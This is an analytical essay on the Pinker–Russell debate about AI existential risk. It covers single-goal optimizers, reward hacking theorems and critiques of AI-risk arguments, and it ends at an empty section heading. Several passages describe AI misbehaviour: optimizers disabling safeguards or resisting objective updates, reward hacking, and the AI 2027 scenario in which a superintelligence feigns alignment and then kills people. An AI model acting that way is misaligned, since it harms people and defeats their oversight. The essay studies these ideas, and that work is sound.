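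Pinker uses ordinary products to argue that designers wouldn't be foolish enough to give a machine a single goal. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. Cars also have brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter, each of which serves some interest besides speed, including the interests of people outside the car. He applied this to self-driving cars in the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A car that has to take the shortest route to the airport will not drive in a straight line through people, trees and fences, because that isn't what its programmers mean by the shortest route. He argues that if even our stupid machines balance several goals, it is odd to expect less of an intelligent one. He also told Russell that investment in AI wasn't going to "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer and with the power to kidnap people".

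Pinker also objects that the machine in Russell's argument would be foolish. He counts the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means as part of intelligence, so he calls a machine that pursues one goal regardless of everything else an example of "artificial stupidity". He writes that only in a television comedy does a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. Rodney Brooks had made much the same objection. Russell replied that a machine may understand a problem and still ignore it because its objective doesn't count that problem, and this reply applies to Pinker too.

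"Self-refuting" is too strong a word for the half about designers, because the story's premises don't contradict each other. The same people can be brilliant at one thing and careless about another. In the podcast Pinker blamed Chernobyl on "Soviet bungling", though the Soviet Union's engineers were good enough to build nuclear reactors. He also conceded to Fridman that some engineers might be irresponsible and need laws to keep them from doing things that were stupid by their own standards. His argument does show that the paperclip story, taken as a forecast, requires several mistakes at once, since someone has to choose a single goal, leave out the testing and hand over enormous power.

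The car is a more mixed example than Pinker allows. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters widely only in the mid-1970s, more than twenty years after a chemist had traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust. So cars were not designed with all their present goals from the start, and people added the goal of cleaner exhaust only after decades of harm. Pinker could accept this, since he thinks safety comes about in this way. In his 2019 essay, he credits governments and engineers with using accident statistics to make technology safer, and says that deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the early twentieth century. But Russell is worried about accidents that would leave people unable to make such corrections.

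In the same essay, Pinker explains why he trusts institutions so much. He recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned his class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker argues that technology has had little to do with how free people are to speak. Governments jailed and guillotined dissenters when people wrote with quills, and today the most technically advanced countries tend to be the freest. He concludes that what people do with a technology depends on norms and laws, and that prophets of AI doom write as if neither existed. His historical argument is strong for tools that governments choose whether to use, but less helpful for a machine that does something its owners didn't choose, which is the kind of failure in dispute here.

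### The food processor and the two-step

Pinker made his most direct charge against Russell in a January 2019 email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, had attacked *Enlightenment Now* in *Salon*, objecting among other things that Pinker had listed Russell among the experts who dismissed the AI threat. Pinker replied that Russell, in the article at issue, had said there were "reasons for optimism" and had given five ways people would manage the risks. To Pinker, these looked like reasons the fears were misconceived in the first place.

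Pinker said he respected Russell as a researcher but accused him of "a two-step common among AI-fear-sowers", in which they first imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. He agreed that a machine built only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, and said that this was why nobody would ever build one. He argued that no complex technology serves one purpose regardless of the consequences: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard". He added that an AI with a single goal would be artificial but not at all intelligent.

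This complaint has some force as a point about rhetoric, since a reader of *Human Compatible* may well come away from the tumor-inducing machine more frightened than the argument warrants. But safety engineers reason the same way all the time, which was the point of Russell's comparison with the nuclear engineer. The exercise is pointless only if everyone already knows what the safeguard is and how to make it. That is true of a food processor, but Russell told Pinker that "we literally do not have a clue" how to bring a machine's ranking of futures close enough to ours.

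The guard on a food processor also works differently from a goal. It typically stops the blade from turning until the lid is in place, so it limits what the machine can do without giving it the goal of protecting fingers. This is enough for a food processor, which doesn't search for ways around its guard, but an optimizer might find one if the guard lowered its score. Pinker anticipated this objection in 2015, when he asked whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards. He answered, "Why would it want to?" and turned immediately to the alpha-male psychology of AI dystopias. His answer to the collateral-damage story therefore relies on his answer to the will-to-power story, and it fails if a machine could have some other reason to get around a safeguard.

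### Versions that need less good sense

Pinker relies heavily on the good sense of engineers. Others make a stronger argument for similar conclusions, based on how people develop and buy technology.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, set out one such version in a 2020 podcast interview. He granted that there are many possible designs for a destructive machine, but denied that this tells us much about which designs engineers will arrive at. He thought that making a system capable and giving it the right goals are likely to go together. For example, a company cannot perfect a household robot's skill at housework first and teach it not to cook the cat later, because a robot that doesn't know what its owner would object to is bad at housework. The company has to correct the robot's goals before it has a product to sell, while the robot is still weak. Garfinkel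 also thought a sudden jump to very powerful AI unlikely. If abilities grow gradually, people have a better chance of noticing and correcting problems as they come up.

Garfinkel's argument improves on Pinker's because it doesn't require anyone to foresee the problem. It works well for omissions from the objective that spoil a weak machine's performance, but poorly for any that do harm only once the machine becomes strong. In the land example, the objective left out parks, but the weaker machine only benefited the residents, so its makers would have found nothing to correct until they gave it more power.

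In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which people and organizations stay in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's work. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. On misaligned goals, they argue that organizations demand reliability in low-stakes uses before they trust a system with anything important. After a few botched travel bookings, a company would drop an assistant that took its instructions too literally, long before anyone proposed letting it run a power grid. Pinker said something similar in 2015, when he expected progress to be slow enough for people to learn from each small step, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports this expectation,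 because customers have their own interest in refusing an unreliable product even if its makers are reckless.

Critics have disputed the pace this account assumes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If it spreads quickly, organizations will have less time to test it on small tasks. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, or normal. That seems logically right. A slow rollout gives people more trials to learn from, but the trials are useful only if a system's conduct in small matters predicts its conduct in large ones. A machine running a power grid has such different options from a travel assistant that the prediction may fail.

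### The argument from limits

Pinker's remaining argument is that the superoptimizer may be impossible, which would make much of the preceding discussion unnecessary. He thinks people treat intelligence as a magic potion that solves any problem if they have enough of it. He sees it as "a contraption of gadgets", a set of modules that each hold knowledge about how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he said there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no omnipotent superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

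In Pinker's account, a machine's power is limited by what it knows. He contrasts a real machine with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the whole future from them. A real machine has to learn about the messy world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them, and faster chips do not shorten a clinical trial or a growing season. Popular Science includes a related point from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI that instantly designs a better processor for itself still has to manufacture it, which takes a factory full of specialized equipment, a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world.

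In the podcast, Russell said that testing could never give much confidence in a superhuman machine, because the testers would have to simulate the entire world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would keep the machine from becoming superintelligent in the way the AI-risk scenarios require, because it could not predict the chaotic reactions of human beings or understand the physical world without doing experiments in real time. He thought that a system built to pursue generic goals would probably show "various forms of error and stupidity", and that this was a reason to build tools for specific problems instead.

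The reply is clever, but the testers have to rule out every serious failure, while the machine can do harm by finding one course of action that people failed to anticipate. It doesn't need the knowledge of Laplace's demon to do this, just as a good general doesn't need to predict every enemy soldier's moves. A powerful machine that makes stupid mistakes is also a concern.

Russell agreed that some ideas about superintelligence were "nonphysical", such as a machine that could predict a person's words to the millisecond a hundred years ahead. He also agreed that intelligence is not a single scale. Chimpanzees have better short-term memories than we do, at least for strings of digits, but this hasn't given them much of an advantage. Still, he thought machines could become more general step by step. In the board game Go, the player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a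 couple of hundred legal moves. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle move each of them ten times a second, which comes to 6,000 small actions a second and a trillion in a little over five years. AI researchers make progress by gradually removing restrictions like those in Go. Russell called it conceivable, if not necessarily plausible, that this would eventually produce machines that make better decisions than people across the board.

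Russell also borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Danny Hillis that something like a superintelligence already exists. A corporation combines many minds and pursues a badly chosen objective, roughly its stream of profits, and the fossil fuel industry has done so for a century despite warnings about the harm. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation is probably more accurate as history, but it also describes an objective that leaves out the damage, so it supports most of Russell's point.

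### The limits in late 2026

In his 2019 essay, Pinker wrote that the AI of the day succeeded where it had enormous training sets, an unchanging environment and an immediate, precise measure of success, and where the problem did not require stepwise or abstract reasoning. He described each system as an idiot savant that could not handle problems it was not set up to solve.

Pinker's doubt about abstract reasoning no longer holds. By late 2026 AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, which takes long chains of abstract steps. Russell had shared some of Pinker's doubts. In the podcast he expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to stop making progress unless researchers brought back older ideas from AI about knowledge and reasoning. Pinker replied that in some ways it already had. As evidence, he said that people who asked Siri or Google for music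 players *without* a camera got a list of players with discussions of their cameras.

Pinker's condition about a precise measure of success has held up better. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. Few human activities have such an exact measure, and in late 2026 AI was still weaker at open-ended tasks that lack one.

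Mathematics also avoids the two obstacles that Pinker named in the podcast: predicting how people will react and waiting for experiments to finish. A machine's success at finding proofs is therefore weak evidence about how it would do in medicine or war.

Pinker underestimated how far machines would get with abstract reasoning, but he was at least partly right about what would slow them down. Machines have advanced fastest where people can state exactly what counts as success and a computer can check it. They are weaker where people have trouble saying what they want, which for now keeps them from being superhuman at running a company or a country. This may offer limited comfort, because the tasks machines have yet to master are the ones for which a correct objective is hardest to write down.

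## What each man conceded in 2020, and what Pinker said later

Pinker ended the Future of Life Institute podcast by saying that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's. This was partly politeness, but he had accepted many of Russell's points over almost two hours, some of them before existential risk came up. The table sorts Pinker's answers to eight claims that Russell made or that Russell's argument depends on.

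| Claim | Pinker's answer in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence does not fix a machine's goals | Accepted |
| A biased hiring program can have the wrong goal | Accepted (he said it himself) |
| A superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace | Accepted |
| AI researchers may need a warning against building one | Accepted, with a "perhaps" |
| AI's usual framework is dangerous | Accepted, if someone builds a general goal-driven system and gives it power |
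| Someone would do that | Refused |
| "Existential" is a helpful word for the risk | Refused |
| The subject deserves the effort it gets | Refused |

### Agreements before the argument began

About a quarter of an hour into the podcast, Pinker supposed that he and Russell agreed that an intelligent system need not have any particular goals, "at least not by definition". The qualification leaves open that engineers who make a system intelligent will normally also give it sensible goals, and Pinker relied on this for the rest of the podcast.

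Later in their discussion of AI's present uses, Russell mentioned a hiring program at Amazon that rejected any résumé containing the word "women's". He thought this kind of bias was serious but technically manageable. Pinker's comment was closer to Russell's wrong-objective argument than Russell's own comment was. Pinker first said that a program trained on an unrepresentative sample is not particularly intelligent. But he added that if a company wants to overcome past inequities, the problem with a program that reproduces them is that "we've given it the wrong goal", not that it lacks intelligence.

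To see why this is Russell's diagnosis, suppose the program is scored on how well it predicts the company's earlier decisions, and the company used to favor men. Membership in a women's chess club then predicts rejection. A more capable program will pick up fainter clues, perhaps in an applicant's choice of words, so it will reproduce the bias more closely.

Pinker's remark doesn't commit him to any view about catastrophe, since a company can inspect a hiring program's choices and withdraw it. But it fits badly with his later claim that only idiots would give a machine one goal, skip the testing and give it control of the planet's infrastructure, because competent engineers evidently do build systems that optimize one incomplete measure. The hiring program's designers had not thought of everything, and the danger was limited because the program had little power.

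### The last forty minutes

The host, Lucas Perry, then asked whether people would build superintelligence and whether it would threaten humanity's existence. Pinker answered first, with his objections to the will-to-power and collateral-damage stories. He also used Russell's own words against him, citing an interview in which Russell had said that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call it building bridges. In the same way, Pinker argued, AI that avoids elementary idiocies "is just AI" and needs no extra safeguards. Pinker used Russell's remark to describe what the field already does, though it makes most sense as a standard the field ought to meet.

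Russell replied that Pinker seemed to be using "intelligent" to mean that a machine behaves as we would wish. On that definition there is no problem, but nobody has explained how to build such a machine. He proposed dropping the word and talking about a superoptimizer instead. In response, Pinker made his plainest concession, agreeing that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, though he added that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent!" That addition doesn't undo the concession, because if a machine is good enough at achieving its goal to be a menace, it makes little practical difference whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

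Russell then argued that adding goals does not help, because many goals together still amount to one ranking of possible futures. In the same answer he said that he did not expect AI to destroy humanity, and that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Pinker replied that he favored engineers' habit of anticipating failures, and he made another concession: "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community". It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. He immediately added that flooded towns and forced antidepressants were too far from reasonable failure modes to belong to ordinary safety work, and he suggested that perhaps both men agreed nobody would empower such a machine. Russell did not take up this suggestion and repeated that his argument did not depend on a machine having one goal.

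They repeated this argument with human happiness as the goal. Pinker called Russell's point an excellent argument against building a universally empowered machine to maximize happiness, but asked whether AI researchers really needed to hear it. Russell answered that testing would not reliably catch a wrong objective, and that the problem could be solved only outside "the conceptual framework that AI has worked in for the last 70 years".

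Pinker's reply began "Well, yes. Certainly", but he agreed only if that framework means optimizing a single generic goal or a short list of them, "like a ranking over possible futures", and the machine has the power to pursue them by any means. He contrasted this with building tools that solve specific problems.

This sentence turns much of the quarrel into a question about what companies build. Pinker had in effect accepted a large part of Russell's reasoning but denied that it applied to anything people would make. Russell's argument depends on the same condition, because a route planner with a bad objective just produces bad routes. The argument becomes alarming only when the optimizer is general and acts on the world with few restraints. Russell thought hundreds of billions of dollars were going into the approach he criticized, while Pinker thought the money was going into useful tools.

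### What Russell gave up

Russell's main concession was that he did not find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He also denied that superintelligence was imminent. He said most experts expected it around the middle of the century, with researchers in China guessing about twenty years and those in the United States and Europe about forty. He was more conservative, and was reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century. Toward the close of the exchange, he admitted that some ideas about superintelligence were "nonphysical".

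Neither man expected deep learning to reach human-level intelligence through larger networks alone, and Russell said he "just smile[d]" when people expected networks a thousand times larger to surpass human intelligence. Companies kept enlarging their networks and also added new ways of training them. Alexander noted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

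Russell thought his argument survived because of the reasons for his optimism, even though a danger that is neither likely nor near doesn't obviously deserve a book. He said people would probably get early warnings. They would either learn to make AI provably safe or, if they could not work out how to prevent a disaster, put strong restrictions on further development. In each case people avoid the disaster by taking the danger seriously, so his forecast already includes the kind of discussion that Pinker thought excessive.

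Russell put the disagreement in terms of the weather, saying that both men expected tomorrow to be sunny, but "we disagree on how to make sure that it's sunny". This position is coherent but hard to test, because if nothing terrible happens, Russell can credit the warnings and Pinker can say they were unnecessary. Russell's confidence in early warnings also brings him closer to Pinker than he acknowledged. His forecast was too optimistic unless warnings come reliably and people act on them, and in that case ordinary engineering may be enough.

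### Who was attacking a straw man

Russell complained early in this part of the podcast that Pinker was "putting up one straw man after another". His example was Bostrom's paperclip machine, which was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Pinker answered that he had taken care to avoid straw men, and that the machine that gives people tumors came from Russell's own book. It did, which is a fair defense against a charge of inventing opponents, but it doesn't answer the point Russell used the example to make. Russell had already explained that he was testing an objective, not predicting that anyone would adopt it.

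Russell's remark that no serious thinker feared a will to dominance came only after this. Pinker said he had some responses, but when his turn came he talked about safety engineering instead. He could have pointed out that his opening statement had attacked two ideas. The first, that intelligence itself brings a desire to dominate, is weak, and Russell rejects it too. The second was that a machine would protect itself to achieve its goal, and Russell defends a related idea. Right after dismissing the will to dominance, Russell cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that a superoptimizer would try to gather computing power and other resources.

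The charge against Pinker is stronger on the number of goals. By the middle of the argument, Russell had said explicitly that his reasoning applies to any list of goals that leaves something out. Pinker replied that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal", which is true of the stories but doesn't answer Russell's reasoning. Pinker then said that the happiness machine and the cancer machine were themselves straw men, meaning designs that nobody proposes and that are easily shown to be bad.

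Russell is partly to blame for this. His memorable examples have one goal, and the one case he gave in the podcast of an omission from a long list was the color of the sky. Changing that would upset people but wouldn't kill them. Pinker treated these illustrations as the argument, but they left out the case that mattered most. A skeptic may reasonably ask for an example of an objective with a thousand sensible terms that still leads to catastrophe, and Russell didn't supply one.

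### "Existential" and the worry budget

Pinker objected throughout to the word "existential", and in his final statement he said it did not help with ordinary concerns over safety, "which we ought to have". He distinguished engineers' discussions of how a system could fail from speculation about how the human species might end. He feared that the word lets people justify any expense. If extinction counts as an infinite harm, then even a minuscule chance of it outweighs everything else. The same reasoning applies to any story of extinction that isn't logically impossible, such as his example of toxic killer gerbils evolving and nibbling everyone to death.

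Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them. That answers the charge that AI risk is an arbitrary fantasy, because people are trying to build very capable machines, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Pinker called such risks potentially "infinitesimal" and Russell called destruction not particularly plausible, and a wide range of probabilities lies between those descriptions.

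Neither man gave a number for the probability of extinction, but its size matters even if the loss is treated as finite. In the podcast Pinker put the world's population at seven and a half billion and annual traffic deaths at one and a quarter million. On those figures, a one percent chance of losing everyone is equivalent, on average, to 75 million deaths, or sixty years of traffic deaths. A one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to 7,500 deaths, or about two days' worth. Pinker's argument about misplaced effort is persuasive at one in a million, but it fails at one percent unless the effort would do nothing to lower the risk.

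Pinker had better grounds for saying that experts often worry about the wrong thing. In the 1970s people feared running out of petroleum, he said, and the problem turned out to be too much of it. He wanted talented people to work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease, and thought that the centers studying existential risk from AI were "misallocating our worry budget". Russell replied that nobody had to stop working on climate change. When biologists learned to engineer organisms, they spent a lot of time on mechanisms to prevent new diseases, and he wanted AI researchers to do the same. Russell's reply is sensible, but it doesn't address Pinker's point that talented people who work on one problem are not working on another.

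Both men used nuclear power as an example. Pinker took it to show the harm done by exaggerated fear, because countries abandoned a clean source of energy after accidents that killed few people compared with fossil fuels. Russell blamed complacency, arguing that the industry ruined its own prospects by failing to prevent those accidents. He said Chernobyl had shrunk the industry by a factor of ten or more, which is an exaggeration, because the world's reactors generated more electricity in 2020 than in 1986. The two lessons are compatible, since an industry can be careless and the public can then overreact. In that case, more attention to possible failures beforehand would have served both men's purposes.

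The word itself does mark a difference that Pinker passed over. In ordinary safety work, people learn from accidents, but nobody can learn from one that leaves no survivors or permanently removes people's ability to correct it. Someone who accepts that such an accident is possible has to find faults by reasoning in advance, which involves the speculation that Pinker disliked.

### Pinker from 2022 to 2024

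In 2022 Pinker still agreed with Russell about goals, but he no longer connected the point to the hiring program. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay by Pinker, a reply, and Pinker's response. Pinker wrote that a goal "must be exogenously built into a system", and defined intelligence roughly as using information to attain goals that trade off against one another. This definition is close to Russell's view, since a machine that trades off goals needs some way to decide which overall outcome is better.

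In his response, Pinker listed what he considered the real dangers of AI: machines might cause mass unemployment, help people deceive one another, or sort people "in ways we find invidious". The last is the problem of the hiring program, which he had attributed in 2020 to a wrong goal. Now he contrasted it with the "preposterously generic single goal" of the usual AI-risk story, as though the two were unrelated. He expected each danger to need a different mixture of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do, and he wondered whether any abstract theory of AI safety would be useful.

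Pinker next corresponded with the writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns. Hanania published their emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* in 2023 and said that such conversations had shifted his own views quite a bit. In the emails, Pinker asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone, and again complained of scenarios in which people give a machine one goal to pursue monomaniacally. He thought that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would find it natural to build a machine to maximize its own power. He repeated his refusals from 2020 and left out the "perhaps" about the common sense of AI researchers.

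By June 2024 Pinker had moved from "perhaps" to the opposite view. In an interview with Michael Moynihan on the podcast *Honestly*, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), he said that giving a machine a single goal without thinking of side effects would be so "patently idiotic" that he did not worry about anyone doing it by accident. He called it a double idiocy, the machine's and the engineer's. He kept his condition about power, but as a joke: "So here's AI safety: don't let them have access to the grid."

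In the same interview, Pinker argued against the idea that a machine would have an urge to dominate, saying, "It wants what we tell it to want." He meant this to be reassuring, and it is if the fear is that machines will spontaneously rebel. But it is also the first premise of Russell's argument, which is that a machine can do harm by pursuing the objective we gave it, as King Midas was harmed by getting what he asked for.

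The other remark came when Pinker described the machine that floods a city to regulate the water behind a dam. Moynihan said that this could happen now, and Pinker answered, "Oh, that could happen now." He may have meant only that machinery fails, since Moynihan went on to talk about aircraft. But if such a flood could happen with existing technology, the story is not self-refuting, contrary to what Pinker had told Russell. It remains doubtful whether the same sort of failure could threaten everybody.

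Later in the same conversation, Moynihan asked whether Americans should worry about their democracy. Pinker thought they should, because "worrying about foreseeable risks" is a way of making them less likely. Russell had defended discussing failure modes in almost the same way. Pinker did not dispute that principle in 2020, but he denied that anyone could foresee the behavior of imaginary machines well enough for the worry to be useful.

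### The quarrel of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport. According to the letter's subtitle, AI's dangers are real, but "doomerism may be counterproductive". He still considers most of the doomers' scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip machine. His examples and verdict are the same as in 2020, but he puts more emphasis on the ordinary dangers.

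Pinker's next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, and sets out to distinguish AI safety from AI doom. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent machine waits until people believe they have solved the problem of its goals. It brings them cures and prosperity, then kills them with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker's favorite answer to Russell is that no engineer would be foolish enough to ask for paperclips and nothing else. That answer would not refute this scenario, because the developers in it have tried to get the machine's goals right.

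The argument about tiny probabilities doesn't fit Alexander either. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Someone who believes that doesn't need to multiply an infinitesimal chance by an infinite harm, so a critic has to dispute the estimate itself, as Pinker evidently did. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, quotes him as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins also has Rand tell the two men that they agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. If that summary is fair, Pinker's practical position had moved somewhat toward the worriers, but his opinion of their reasoning had not changed. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, returned to the old question four days after the essay, introducing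 a podcast with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

### Russell's forecast since 2020

Russell's position shifted more than Pinker's. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Pinker had said AI was distracting people from dangers that included these two.

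Russell's sense of the timing changed as well. In 2020 the only date he would commit to was the end of the century. In May 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They urged people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within that decade or the next, but they did not predict that it would. The two appeals of 2023 give no probability of disaster, so they don't show how much his estimate rose.

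In 2020, Russell told Pinker he was optimistic partly because people would probably put "very strong restrictions on further development" if they saw the danger coming and could not prevent it. Three years later he asked for a restriction of that kind, a six-month pause, but it did not happen.

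## Whether more goals or more understanding would solve the problem

Pinker gave two reasons why no real machine would behave like the one in Russell's argument. First, designers would give a machine many goals, just as they give a car brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Second, a machine that ignored everything except its goal would not be intelligent. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring" and proposed dropping the word "intelligent". Computer scientists have since proved theorems about incomplete objectives, and researchers can now use language models to test whether a machine that understands people's intentions also acts on them.

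### From many goals to one ranking

Russell accepted that machines have several goals. He mentioned that Uber's software weighs several when it takes a passenger to the airport, and that the field of multi-attribute utility theory has studied such trade-offs for more than fifty years. But he argued that a machine with several goals must still choose when they conflict, and that any consistent way of choosing ranks the possible outcomes from better to worse.

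Suppose a route planner has two goals, to save time and to save tolls, and treats a minute as worth 50 cents.

| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 30 | $12 | $27.00 |
| Ring road | 40 | $4 | $24.00 |
| Back roads | 55 | $0 | $27.50 |

The two goals produce one ranking, with the ring road first. Valuing a minute at a dollar puts the expressway first, but still produces only one ranking. A fourth route might take 39 minutes, cost $4 and pass a primary school as the children are going home. At 50 cents a minute, its combined cost is $23.50, so it ranks first. The designer can add safety as a third goal, but anything that all three goals omit will still have no effect on the ranking.

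This reasoning also applies to a strict rule, such as never driving past a school, because the rule just ranks every route that breaks it below all the others. The only exceptions are machines that leave some options unranked and machines that don't choose between outcomes at all. Pinker's car doesn't choose. Its brakes and muffler serve different purposes, but the driver weighs those purposes against each other. The car is therefore a poor reply to Russell, who was talking about machines that choose, though it fits Pinker's advice to build tools instead.

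Calling the number of goals a "red herring" is still too dismissive. The number doesn't change the form of Russell's argument, but it does affect how much the objective leaves out. In the earlier example of the town and its land, adding parks to the objective recovered more than half of what the town had lost.

Russell used the color of the sky to illustrate what people would forget to include in a list of goals. They would leave it out because nobody has been able to change it. A more capable machine can change more things, so a list that was good enough for a weaker machine may have gaps for a stronger one. Russell didn't explain why a machine would change the sky's color, but it might do so as a side effect of cooling the planet. One cheap way to do that would be to spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, which would probably make blue skies whiter. A machine with separate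 goals for temperature, cost and crop yields would give no weight to that change.

### What the theorems assume

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), written at Russell's research center in Berkeley, derives one set of conditions under which an optimizer pushes variables left out of its objective to harmful extremes. In the paper's model, people value *L* features of the world, but the machine's objective includes only a smaller number of them, *J*. More of any feature is better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The machine keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its score.

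Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system improves its score, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. People end up worse off than when they started, although the score has risen about sevenfold.

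A fall from 16 to 14.1 is no catastrophe, but the main theorem covers much worse cases. Under two conditions, the machine will eventually push human welfare below any given level, however low, whichever features the designers listed. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last or takes more resources to provide. Second, an omitted feature must be able to get bad enough to bring welfare below that level. In the recommendation example, the omitted features can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. The theorem's unlimited harm therefore depends on what the designers forgot as well as on the machine. Forgetting water or breathable air, which people need to survive, is more dangerous than forgetting what keeps a news feed interesting.

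A skeptic can deny that everything competes for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine keeps every feature missing from its objective at its current level, and the objective values the included features correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain for people. They admit that this is hard to arrange, because the designer has to protect a large set of features that nobody has written down. Many ordinary tools, such as spelling checkers, leave those features alone simply because they can affect very little.

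The skeptic can also deny that anyone will let the machine run forever with the same objective. The theorem describes where optimization ends up, and in the recommendation example people gain for quite a while first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version in which people replace the objective at regular intervals, each time listing the features that matter most in the current state of the world. People then gain in every round, as long as the machine makes no pointless sacrifices and changes the world slowly relative to how often people update the objective. If the machine also leaves the unlisted features alone, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

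This is close to Pinker's picture of engineers who keep adjusting their products, and it shows that an incomplete objective need not be disastrous. But this approach works only if the machine doesn't interfere with the updates. If people can assume only that the machine's score will rise, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

### When a score is safe to raise

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what people meant it to capture. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when an imperfect score is safe no matter how a machine raises it. They call a score *unhackable* if raising it can never make things worse by the owner's real values.

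They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Suppose its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each but gives the robot points only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it as it is, this score is unhackable, because a higher-scoring choice is never worse for her. If she gives points only for the attic, the score is hackable. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though she would prefer the two clean rooms.

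Leaving something out of the score can therefore be safe, but this depends on the robot having few options. Suppose the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and its score again counts the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40 percent of the time scores only 0.4 but is worth 1.4. The worse plan now gets the higher score, although the same score was safe when the robot had fewer options.

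Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a machine can choose any policy, including random ones, an imperfect score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the owner's values do, except in the trivial case where one of the two rates every policy as equally good. But if the machine has only a finite list of policies that differ in their effects, there is always a nontrivial, unhackable score that differs from the owner's values.

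This result doesn't prove Russell right, because the test is extremely strict. A dishwashing robot's score fails it if some policy would solve climate change but leave the plates dirty, since the score ranks that policy below washing up and people would rank it above. That mismatch is no reason to worry about the robot. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable score need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect scores for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

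Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical definition. They compare the optimized system with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call the result reward hacking only if the system does worse by the true measure. By this definition, a robot that cleans only the attic is not reward hacking if nobody cleaned the house before, but the recommendation system that takes its users from 16 to 14.1 is. This definition suits the debate better because neither Pinker nor Russell was asking whether machines would be perfect.

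### Sensible goals and a power grid

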